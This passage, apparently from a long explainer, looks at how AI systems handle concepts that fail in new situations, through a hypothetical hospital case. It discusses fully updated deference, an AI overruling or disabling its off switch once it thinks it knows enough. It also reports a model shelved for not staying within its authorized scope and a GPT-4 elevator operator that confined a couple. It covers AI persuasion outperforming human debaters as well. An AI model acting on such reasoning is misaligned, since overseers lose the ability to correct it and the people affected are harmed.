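2. It looks through the earlier situations in which it asked for help because they were unfamiliar, and finds the most similar one in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If the distance to that situation is at most $\varepsilon$, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks the mentor, copies her and remembers the case.

The agent also asks at random from time to time, to improve its usual policy.

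The main assumption is *local generalization*. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $m(s)$ is what the mentor would do there, then for some number $L$ and all states $s$ and $s'$:

$$\big|\mu(s, m(s)) - \mu(s, m(s'))\big| \le L\,\|s - s'\|$$

In words, the mentor's advice for a similar state is almost as safe as her advice for the current one, and any extra risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two states. The agent doesn't need to know the constant of proportionality, $L$, but it must measure distances perfectly, observe everything relevant, and know a limited set of policies that includes the mentor's.

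Under these assumptions, the agent eventually performs almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. Suppose it runs for $T$ steps and $n$ numbers describe each state. Its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor shrinks roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Both its total loss of reward and the number of questions grow roughly in proportion to:

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

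The exponent is below 1, so the share of steps on which the agent asks falls towards zero. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), covered only avoiding catastrophe, which an agent might do without being very useful.

### Familiarity in a complex environment

Plaut and colleagues set the threshold for familiarity at $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$. For a million steps, the quantities are:

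| | $n = 2$ | $n = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, $T^{-1/(n+1)}$ | 0.01 | about 0.52 |
| Scale of the extra risk, $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ | 0.10 | about 0.72 |
| Scale of the number of questions, $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ | 100,000 | about 720,000 |

The last two rows leave out constant factors, so they show only how the bounds change with $n$. With two features, the agent goes ahead only if its situation is almost identical to an earlier one, but with twenty it accepts much larger differences. For example, if every feature runs from 0 to 1, the agent could treat a patient as familiar if nineteen measurements match an earlier patient's and the twentieth differs by 0.5.

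Even with this looser standard, the bound allows the agent to ask on most steps, because covering a twenty-dimensional space takes a huge number of examples. To bring the threshold down to 0.01, the agent would have to plan for $10^{42}$ steps. A hospital's records contain far more than twenty features, so the theorem offers little practical protection there unless a few numbers can summarize what matters. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that when $n$ is large, their bounds barely improve on asking every time, but they expect that an initial set of examples would help considerably. They also compare needing perfect distances to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar data, which nobody has.

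The result also depends on how the agent describes each situation. Plaut and colleagues discuss two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which would normally carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk jumped at 3 mm, size alone would be a misleading description, and a better one would treat the two spots as very different. Local generalization also fails if the agent describes patients only by heart and brain readings, because a suspended patient then matches a corpse, and the mentor's advice about the corpse would kill the patient.

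Even if the description is perfect, the theorem only compares the agent with its mentor. If the mentor would take the suspended patients' kidneys, an agent that took the same kidneys would have no regret in the mathematical sense.

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) also has a mentor, but it plans for the worst of the world models it finds plausible, much like the cautious robot that avoided lava. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as close to 1 as the designers like, avoid causing any unprecedented event of a chosen level of complexity. It also does at least as well as its mentor in the long run.

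The designers don't have to define "bad", and the agent doesn't need a measure of distance. This helps with missing concepts because the agent can avoid a new kind of harm that nobody has named, but it also avoids new kinds of benefit. It would probably never have suspended anyone, so the disputed ward wouldn't exist, but many of the forty might have died of their strokes. Cohen and Hutter don't offer a practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind, since the calculations are feasible only with very simple sets of models. Plaut and colleagues add that such reward guarantees measure an agent's performance from wherever it has ended up, so an agent could ruin its prospects early and still count as successful.

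### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it can learn from the person. But a system that is unsure what people want may do even better by studying them first, as *updated deference*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, explains. Once it has learned everything it can, it has "fully updated" and has no further reason to defer.

This could happen with the numbers from the earlier example. Suppose the system has studied the hospital's records until it assigns a 99.9% probability to an action being good. It then estimates that acting now is worth 9.95. Even a person who is never wrong could improve on that by only 0.04, which is too little to justify asking. If someone who is right 90% of the time says "no" anyway, the system still assigns a 99.1% probability to the action being good and estimates that overruling her is worth about 9.5.

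This matters because the system may have started with a wrong idea of what it was supposed to learn. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, raised this objection to the research program of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to cover the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. People could tell the AI which color they like, but it was never uncertain about whether to make paperclips.

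Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized part of the problem. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. They note that if the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, gather information from them and then decide for itself.

One reply is that studying people can't reveal a view the committee hasn't formed, so a system that understood this would stay uncertain until the committee decided. This is correct but incomplete, because a very capable system might predict how the committee would rule after a month of discussion and conclude that the discussion was unnecessary. It would see why it should still wait only if it cared about who makes the decision as well as what they decide.

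Designers could instead try to keep the system uncertain forever, but it would then be more uncertain than the evidence supports, and the off-switch calculations suggest that this makes a system less useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves open whether designers could build in starting beliefs that favor deferring.

### Deference as a disposition of its own

A more direct reply is to train the system to ask and to accept correction regardless of its own estimates. It would stop when told to even if it was 99.9% sure that stopping was a mistake, just as a soldier can obey a ceasefire he thinks is foolish.

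Always asking and obeying can be worse than doing nothing. In the earlier example, it is worth −1.6 points per decision when the person is right only 60% of the time. The reason to do it anyway is that the system's estimates may be wrong in ways it can't detect. When the system was 95% confident but should have been 70% confident, always asking the more reliable person would have been worth 9.1 points more per decision than trusting its own calculation. Developers who can't yet verify a system's confidence therefore have a good reason to prefer that it always ask, especially where errors are irreversible.

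Building the habit is harder. Earlier researchers tried to write it into the agent's goal. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off, which nobody wants. Training avoids the need for a formula, but a trained disposition comes from examples and might not extend to strange cases any better than the concept of "living" does. Even to follow a seemingly simple order like "stop," a system that runs the suspension equipment has to know that it should halt its own plans and keep the machines on.

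A system's willingness to defer to humans also doesn't improve the answers they give. If the committee misunderstands suspension, a perfectly obedient system will act on that misunderstanding.

### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is probably the largest study of whether agents ask in practice. Anthropic says it trains Claude models to ask clarifying questions when tasks are ambiguous. Its researchers analyzed 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, using Claude to classify each task's complexity and why work stopped. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

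The most common reasons for stopping were:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords, tokens or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of these involve missing details or permissions. The list has no separate category for questions about what a concept should mean in a new situation, which are presumably rare in programming.

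The results are consistent with the agent asking more when it is less sure, but they are weak evidence that it asks well. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features of the product may affect the numbers. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the sessions by hand, so the classifications depend largely on Claude's own judgment. The data also come from one company's product over a few months in late 2025 and early 2026. Software is unusually easy to test, so a user who gives the agent a bad answer may find out within minutes, while the ethics committee might not find out for six years.

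When to ask also depends on the people being asked. New users let Claude Code run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they had switched from approving steps to watching for trouble. Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every action, since this could slow work down without making it safer. That argument is reasonable where people can spot trouble, but on the ward a doctor could watch the entire operation and see nothing wrong.

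Developers also have to stop agents from continuing when they should ask a human. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

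## Explaining the question to people who lack the concept

The hospital system can't just ask whether the patient in bed 14 is alive, because a doctor would answer by the old test of pulse and brain activity. Before the ethics committee can rule on how to treat her, it has to learn what suspension is and why the word "alive" doesn't settle the question.

### Translation, examples and consequences

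The quickest way to explain a new concept is to compare it to familiar ones and point out where each comparison fails. "Suspension is like a coma" conveys that the patient may wake up, but wrongly suggests that her brain is active. "Suspension is like death, except that doctors can reverse it" correctly implies that her brain is inactive, but leaves out the permanence that makes death so serious. The committee should hear both comparisons and what is wrong with each.

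Translation is sometimes possible even when a system never learned from people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers recovered many human chess concepts from the internal activations of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, although it was trained without human games. But this only helps with concepts people already have.

The system could also teach by example. It might describe a hypothermia victim, a coma patient, a corpse and several suspended patients, and explain what happened to each. It could then check that the committee members understand the facts by asking them to predict what will happen to patients they haven't heard about, before anyone asks for their judgment.

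A third approach is to leave the concept aside and set out what would follow from each ruling:

| Ruling | Kidney | Equipment | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | Surgeons may not take it | Must keep running | Can't bury her or inherit |
| Dead | Surgeons may take it with the usual consent | Hospital may switch it off | May bury her and inherit |
| A new status | Needs its own rule | Needs its own rule | Needs its own rule |

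A list of consequences is closest to the decision the committee has to make. However, the members can't weigh anything the system left out, such as whether doctors should wake patients each year to see their children. The committee will probably need examples to learn the facts and the list to make the decision.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that experts can learn a new concept from a machine comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero used and people did not. They treated a concept as a direction $v$ in the network's activations, and found and filtered candidates as follows:

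1. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations of the game. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and others that it rated worse, using positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.
2. They looked for a direction along which the preferred continuation scored at least as high as the worse one at every step $t$. Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations for the two continuations:

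$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \;\text{ for all } t$$

   Minimizing $\|v\|_1$ keeps most entries of $v$ at zero, which removes irrelevant detail. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

3. To test whether a concept was teachable, they found positions that exemplified it and an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in under 20% of them. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Filtering for teachability removed 97.6% of the concepts.
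4. To test novelty, they tried to reconstruct $v$ from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, which removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. The researchers then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

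| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

The grandmasters managed this without a name or description for any concept. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and this weakness later made it worthwhile to give up White's queen. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept.

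The researchers call the study a proof of concept, because four people is a small sample and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The training may also have taught the grandmasters simply to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped rule this out, but the researchers made that comparison only for the AI student. Some broader evidence comes from the board game Go, where human players have improved by learning from the unconventional moves of superhuman AI, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

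### Why chess is an easier case

A puzzle counted as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. This standard is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero plays better than any human and everyone agrees on what winning means. If the hospital scored the committee by how often it agreed with the system about who is alive, the committee might score well only because the system was persuasive. The hospital can test whether members correctly predict which patients will wake up, but it has no set of correct answers for how to treat those patients.

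The grandmasters also wanted to win both before and after the lessons. But committee members who learn about suspension may change their minds about what matters in a life, and no score can show whether that change is an improvement.

Finally, the researchers could discard concepts that were hard to teach, and they chose world champions because they suspected that only experts at the frontier of human knowledge could learn the remaining ones. The hospital has to explain suspension even if it is hard to teach, and its audience might be a lawyer, a chaplain and two nurses.

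### Coining a shared word

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and AI systems need new words for concepts that only one side has. A long description might convey the same idea, but people can't easily combine it with other words the way they combine "house" with "boat". A new word also reminds people that a machine's concept may differ from the human one it resembles. The paper also argues that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts, in response to the objection that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway.

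Their method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word. In one experiment, a model had to guess a number from 1 to 9, but it guessed 5 or 7 so often that, on average, it had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number in 100 tries. A new word trained to mean "varied" made its guesses much more diverse.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers. On average, the words moved the model 92% of the way from its default behavior to the behavior in the training examples. When they replaced each word with the model's own English description of it, the figure was 83%.

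The model offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that made it answer in a single sentence. Asking for "a lack answer" shortened its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and it shortened a different model's responses too. But few people would guess that "lack" means "brief". The hospital's committee and the system could likewise agree on a word for the patients' condition and mean different things by it. These experiments measured how models responded to new words, so they don't show that people would understand those words.

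A new word can also favor one answer. "Suspended" implies that something will resume, while "clinically dead but restartable" would emphasize death. If the system chooses the name, it may influence the ruling before anyone has discussed the patients.

### How an explanation can decide the answer

Even an accurate explanation can push people toward a conclusion. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that one program would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read the same options described in deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first program, and only 22% chose that program.

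The hospital system could ask, "May we take a kidney from a woman who is due home in six years?" or "May a dying man have a kidney from a body with no heartbeat or brain activity?" Both descriptions are true, but they may well get different answers. A system that reports honestly can therefore still determine the ruling by which description it chooses, perhaps without intending to.

A deliberate attempt to persuade could be much more effective. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations, most of which aimed to change someone's opinion about a British policy. AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten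 them didn't close the gap.

The AI systems' main advantage appears to have been the amount of information they provided. Their messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers limited the systems to human message length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and listeners mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

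These systems were trying to persuade, while the hospital system is supposed to explain. But the researchers had told them to persuade by providing information, so their persuasion could look almost identical to explanation to the committee. AI's lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points compared with 5.4), which is worrying for a topic nobody on the committee has heard of. However, the participants were online volunteers discussing familiar policies, and a committee that debates for weeks may be harder to sway.

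Better teaching could increase the risk. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should infer what a user knows and finds confusing, then adapt its explanations. The same information about a committee member would also help the model predict which arguments would win her over. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach is less suitable for high-stakes cases where a model may be deceptive.

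### Whether people's values are reliable in strange situations

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suspects that human values, much like image classifiers, give sensible answers only within a small range of familiar situations and almost random answers outside it. New technology could take people out of that range faster than their moral thinking can develop.

If he is right, even a well-meaning AI system could do damage by asking people what they want, because it might come across an argument that is wrong but extremely convincing. Deliberate manipulation is also easier to learn than protection against it. A manipulator can check whether its target now agrees, but a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that. An AI system that recognized the problem might avoid asking people but be unable to decide without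 them.

Critics have replied that people can reason explicitly as well as react by instinct, so they can notice when a situation is strange. Dai accepts that reasoning and instinct can check each other, but points out that they can also fail together, as they do in people who join cults. Another objection is that human values can't be wrong if they are the standard an AI system is supposed to follow. Dai answers that we shouldn't treat a random reaction to a bizarre case as someone's real values.

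That answer is convincing when a trivial change of wording changes a person's verdict, because she would probably agree that something had gone wrong. It is harder to apply when she gives the same surprising verdict every time, since that verdict could be a mistake or a considered view. Dai's claim that values are *mostly* unreliable outside familiar situations remains a conjecture, because framing experiments show instability only in particular cases. Natural selection may also have shaped some human values in ways that make them untrustworthy, a separate reason for doubt that Dale and Saad give in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*.

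### Safeguards against a leading question

The hospital could ask several people or AI systems to explain suspension independently. If the committee reaches the same view after each explanation, the wording probably didn't determine that view. But AI systems that learned from similar data may all choose the same misleading comparison, so at least one explanation should come from someone outside the hospital, such as a patient's relative.

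It could also appoint advocates for opposing rulings. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known support for this. In that study, people answered questions about stories they couldn't read. They were right 88% of the time after following a debate between two AI models, compared with 60% without one. But those questions had correct answers that one debater could support with quotations. On the ward, a debate may reveal a consequence that one advocate left out, but it can't confirm that the winner is right. The advocates should have equal limits on length and speed, because those limits mattered a lot in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. Limits alone don't make an explanation neutral, since the restricted AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

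Time for reflection may help too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That suggests the committee shouldn't vote on the day it hears the explanation. But the participants may have just forgotten the conversation, and a committee that forgot how suspension works would be no better able to rule than before. The man who needs a kidney may also be unable to wait that long.

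A citizens' panel brings in people who don't work for the hospital and gives them time to question experts. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 ordinary members, considered abortion over several weekends, and 64% of those voting supported making it available without restriction as to reasons. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. This is good evidence that ordinary people can work through a difficult moral question and reach a result the public will accept. It is weaker evidence that they can do so when they lack the relevant concepts, because the members already knew what pregnancy was. Organizers also choose which experts a panel hears.

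The easiest safeguard is to record how the answers vary with the wording. The hospital could randomly give half the committee one description and half the other before the members talk to each other. With only twelve members, though, this comparison would detect only very large effects. Suppose five of six members approved the operation after one description and two of six after the other. Even if the wording had no effect, a random split of those seven supporters would put at least five in the first group about 12% of the time. A panel of several hundred people would give a much clearer result.

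If the answers change with the wording, the system should show the members both sets of answers and ask them to explain the difference. It shouldn't pick the version that supports its own view, or average the votes and call the result the committee's opinion. Some members may find that one description left out a fact they care about, which a better explanation can fix. If their answers still depend on the wording after that, they have no settled view for the system to follow, and it should leave the patients' kidneys in place while the committee continues deliberating.

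## How courts extended the concept of a search to new technologies

Judges have to decide the cases before them, even when nobody who wrote the law imagined the facts. Judges have therefore had a lot of practice at extending concepts to new inventions, and they publish their reasons.

### Open texture

In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most concepts we use to describe the world aren't defined for every possible case. People define gold well enough to tell it from other metals, but they wouldn't know what to call a substance that passed every chemical test for gold and gave off a new kind of radiation. He also imagined a cat that could come back from the dead when ordinary cats couldn't.

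Waismann called this *open texture* and distinguished it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already hesitate over whether ordinary piles of sand count as heaps. Nobody hesitates to call ordinary gold "gold", but a strange enough discovery could make people unsure whether the word applies.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the term into law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought the words of a rule have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where the words don't determine the answer and the judge has to choose.

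*Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton, 2023) argues that Waismann and Hart were describing different things. Waismann was explaining why nobody can completely verify a statement about the world, while Hart's examples are closer to ordinary vagueness. Thornton blames the English translation, which leaves out the word "concepts" from Waismann's German phrase, meaning "porosity of concepts". Another view is that the examples lie on a single scale, from cases that are easy to foresee to cases that nobody could foresee. In practice, whoever wrote the park rule could have added a line about bicycles, but the hospital's directors could hardly have added one about suspension.

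Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied to Hart in 1958 that purpose guides even the plain cases. Suppose residents want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is obviously a vehicle, yet we can't tell whether the rule forbids this one without asking what the rule is for. Fuller also imagined a ban on sleeping in a railway station. A passenger nods off in his seat while waiting for a late train, and another man lies down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep yet. The ban is surely aimed at the second man.

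If Fuller is right, a system should consider the purpose of an instruction even when its words are clear, as with the suspended patients, who are plainly dead by the old test.

### Five decisions about searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1791, protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant to conduct a search, so courts have to decide what counts as one. At the time, officials who wanted to know what was happening inside a house usually had to go in, so nobody needed to decide whether the Amendment was about the entry or the loss of privacy. The US Supreme Court's opinion in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) recounts how later inventions let officials intrude on privacy without entering.

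In *Olmstead* (1928), federal agents had tapped a bootlegger's telephone lines without entering his property. The Court kept physical intrusion as the test and ruled 5–4 that there had been no search, leaving Congress to protect telephone calls if it wished. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting, accepted that the framers of the Fourth Amendment couldn't have imagined a wiretap, but thought they had meant to protect people from every unjustified intrusion on their privacy, whatever the method.

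In *Katz* (1967), FBI agents had recorded a gambler's calls with a device on the outside of a public phone booth. The Court ruled that this was a search because it violated his privacy, and no longer required a physical intrusion. Later judges adopted the test in Justice John Harlan's separate opinion, which defined a search as an intrusion on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. *Katz* left open which expectations are reasonable. In the 1970s, the Court held that people had no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the phone numbers they dialed, because they had voluntarily given that information to a company. Lawyers call this the *third-party doctrine*.

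In *Kyllo* (2001), agents used a thermal imager to measure the heat coming from a house without entering it. The device didn't show anything intimate. The Court kept the special protection of the home and ruled that this was a search, because the device revealed something that agents once had to go inside to learn. But the rule covered only devices that the public didn't generally use, so the Court left open whether this would still be a search if thermal imagers became common.

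In *Carpenter* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a customer's location records from phone companies. Such records could show nearly everywhere a customer had been, information police had rarely gathered before because following someone for weeks was so expensive. The Court gave more weight to how much the records revealed than to the fact that a company held them. It did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period, or for every phone near a crime scene, would also be a search.

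*Chatrie* raised both of those questions. After an armed robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police got a *geofence* warrant, which made Google search its records for phones that had been within 150 meters of the credit union. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this was a search. Google's records were more precise than those in *Carpenter*, with about 720 readings a day compared with 101. Even a short trip to a psychiatrist or a defense lawyer can reveal a lot.

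The Court left the lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), it is still unclear whether any geofence warrant can be valid.

The table compares the Court's rulings with two possible tests for a search. The second combines *Katz* with a strict third-party doctrine.

| Police method | Physical intrusion | Privacy, except for shared information | The Court's ruling |
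|---|---|---|---|
| Tapping phone lines (1928) | Not a search | Search | Not a search |
| Recording calls from a booth (1967) | Not a search | Search | Search |
| Measuring a home's heat (2001) | Not a search | Search | Search |
| Seven days of phone locations (2018) | Not a search | Not a search | Search |
| Two hours of phone locations (2026) | Not a search | Not a search | Search |

From *Katz* until 2018, the second test matched the Court's rulings in these cases, so judges could apply it for decades without deciding whether it mattered how much the shared information revealed.

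### The disagreement in Chatrie

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent argued that *Carpenter* didn't extend this far. The police had obtained only two hours of data, the geofence centered on a public place, and Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service, which most account holders don't use. Alito would have applied the third-party doctrine.

He also thought the Court shouldn't have taken the case. Google had stopped storing this data on its own servers in 2025, so police could no longer use the same procedure. The ruling was unlikely to help Chatrie, because courts can admit evidence that police collected in good faith under a defective warrant. NC Criminal Law agrees that Chatrie will probably gain nothing, but points out that many other apps still collect locations.

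The majority answered the argument about duration well. The government conceded that following someone into a private home for two hours would "probably" be a search, and police can't know where a phone has been until they look. The dissent is stronger on choice, since people can use a phone without this service. The majority replied that Google had pressed users to turn it on without explaining how much it recorded, and that nearly everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something.

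The justices disagreed about what *Carpenter* had settled. In that case, one phone company had handed over 127 days of records, and police had ordered seven days from another. The dissent compared the two hours of data in Chatrie's case with the 127 days, while the majority said that *Carpenter* had covered any period of a week or more.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but rejected the *Katz* test. He complained that nobody knows whether it concerns the privacy people do expect or the privacy they should expect. He considered the records Chatrie's property, much like a diary, because Chatrie could edit or delete them. Both approaches protect Chatrie, but they could lead to different results for records that a company keeps for its own use and its customers never see.

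### A procedure and its costs

The hospital could borrow a procedure from these cases:

1. Find the purpose of the rule. Brandeis asked what the Amendment's authors wanted to prevent, not which devices they knew about.
2. Compare the new case with settled ones, feature by feature.
3. Decide only what the case requires, as the Court did when it stopped at seven days in *Carpenter*.
4. Publish the reasons on both sides. Brandeis lost, but later judges could use his argument.
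5. Allow revision, as when *Katz* abandoned the test from *Olmstead*.

The ethics committee might begin by ruling only that surgeons may not take organs from suspended patients whom doctors expect to revive. It could explain why and leave burial and inheritance for later.

This procedure can be slow. The Court took 39 years to get from *Olmstead* to *Katz*, though Congress restricted wiretapping by statute in the meantime. Narrow rulings also leave other judges unsure how to rule. In Chatrie's case, the trial judge found an unconstitutional search, a divided panel of appeal judges found no search, and the full appeals court split 7–7. State courts have disagreed about a similar method, in which police ask a search engine company who looked up certain words. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that Colorado's courts required a warrant for this and Pennsylvania's didn't.

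The first step can also fail because people disagree about the purpose. The majority in *Chatrie* thought the Amendment was meant to prevent pervasive surveillance, while Gorsuch tied it to the things it lists. Careful comparison with earlier cases can't settle that dispute, because the purpose determines which similarities count.

### Legal interpretation for AI instructions

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether legal methods could make AI systems apply written principles more consistently. The study adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Anthropic's Claude models and had five open models judge whether responses in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that a response must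 "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in over 85% of them.

Some of this disagreement is probably about whether a rule applies at all, rather than what it means. For example, a model asked for a soup recipe has to guess whether a rule about humanity's benefit applies. Courts usually settle whether a law applies before they apply it, but He and colleagues point out that training methods based on written principles include no explicit check for this.

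They measured disagreement by entropy, where $P(y)$ is the share of interpreters who reach judgment $y$:

$$D = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

If all five models agree, $D$ is 0. A 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97.

He et al. tried two remedies and report that both significantly improved consistency. The first was to tell every model to use the same method of interpretation, chosen from 12 based on legal practice. Some of these methods stick closely to the text, while others follow its purpose. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, models disagreed the most or nearly the most when they had no assigned method, but for some rules only a few of the methods helped. The second remedy was to rewrite a rule repeatedly until a single model gave more consistent answers across the 12 methods.

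Allowing fewer methods can increase disagreement, although they also claim that in theory it can't. Suppose three methods protect a suspended patient and one doesn't, so $D$ is 0.81. If the developers then forbid two of the three protective methods, one remaining method protects the patient and the other doesn't, so $D$ rises to 1.

A bigger problem is that answers can be consistent and still wrong. The *Olmstead* test was easy to apply because agents had either entered a property or not, so judges using it could have agreed for decades while wiretapping spread. Five models could likewise all wrongly conclude that everyone on the ward is dead.

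Reasoning from a rule's purpose also has dangers. In another example from the paper, GPT-4 played the operator of an elevator and had to follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. When it learned that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, it shut a couple in the elevator to keep them safe. A human official who did that would probably have to justify it to a court. AI training, as He and colleagues observe, has no comparable review of how a model interprets its rules.

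### What a fast system would lack

Courts mostly rule after the event, when the facts are known, and they can often correct a mistake by excluding evidence or ordering a new trial. The hospital system has to decide before the surgeon operates, and a later ruling cannot undo the operation.

Courts also take cases one at a time, so each ruling can guide the next, but they can fall behind new technology. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The Supreme Court didn't rule on these warrants until 2026. A system that met 100 gaps a day, as in the earlier example, would have met about 260,000 in the seven years between the robbery and the ruling. If copies of it ran 500 hospitals, they could all act on the same mistaken interpretation in one afternoon, before a person had reviewed any of the cases.

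The judges in *Olmstead* disagreed about the law, but they shared the concepts they needed, since they all knew what a private conversation was and could imagine someone listening in. The ethics committee has no comparable experience of suspension.

People can also appeal to a higher court, but only if they know something has happened to them. Chatrie could object because prosecutors used the data against him, but most of the other 18 people in the first batch probably never heard about it. The suspended patients can't object, so someone would have to speak for each of them before the system acted on its own interpretation.

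An AI system has one advantage over courts, because its developers can apply a new ruling to every copy at once. They could also design it so that when one copy finds a gap, all the others stop taking irreversible actions that depend on the same question until that question is decided, much as a judge can suspend an order during an appeal. This works only if the copies recognize that their cases raise the same question, and even then some patients may die during the pause.

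To keep the pause short, the hospitals would need a body that can issue a general rule before anyone has lost a kidney. US federal courts can't do this because they have to wait for a dispute.

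## How medicine redefined death and the embryo

Some medical institutions can issue a general rule without waiting for a dispute. In August 1968, a committee of 13 at Harvard Medical School proposed a new test for death. Patients on ventilators could show some of the old signs of death but not others, so doctors had to decide which signs mattered.

American law still relied on the old signs. In 1957, a car crash in Arkansas killed Hugh Smith and left his wife Lucy in a coma until she died 17 days later. Someone with a stake in who died first argued that both had died in the crash, because neither regained consciousness. The state's supreme court wouldn't hear the medical evidence for this and held that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead".

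### The Harvard committee

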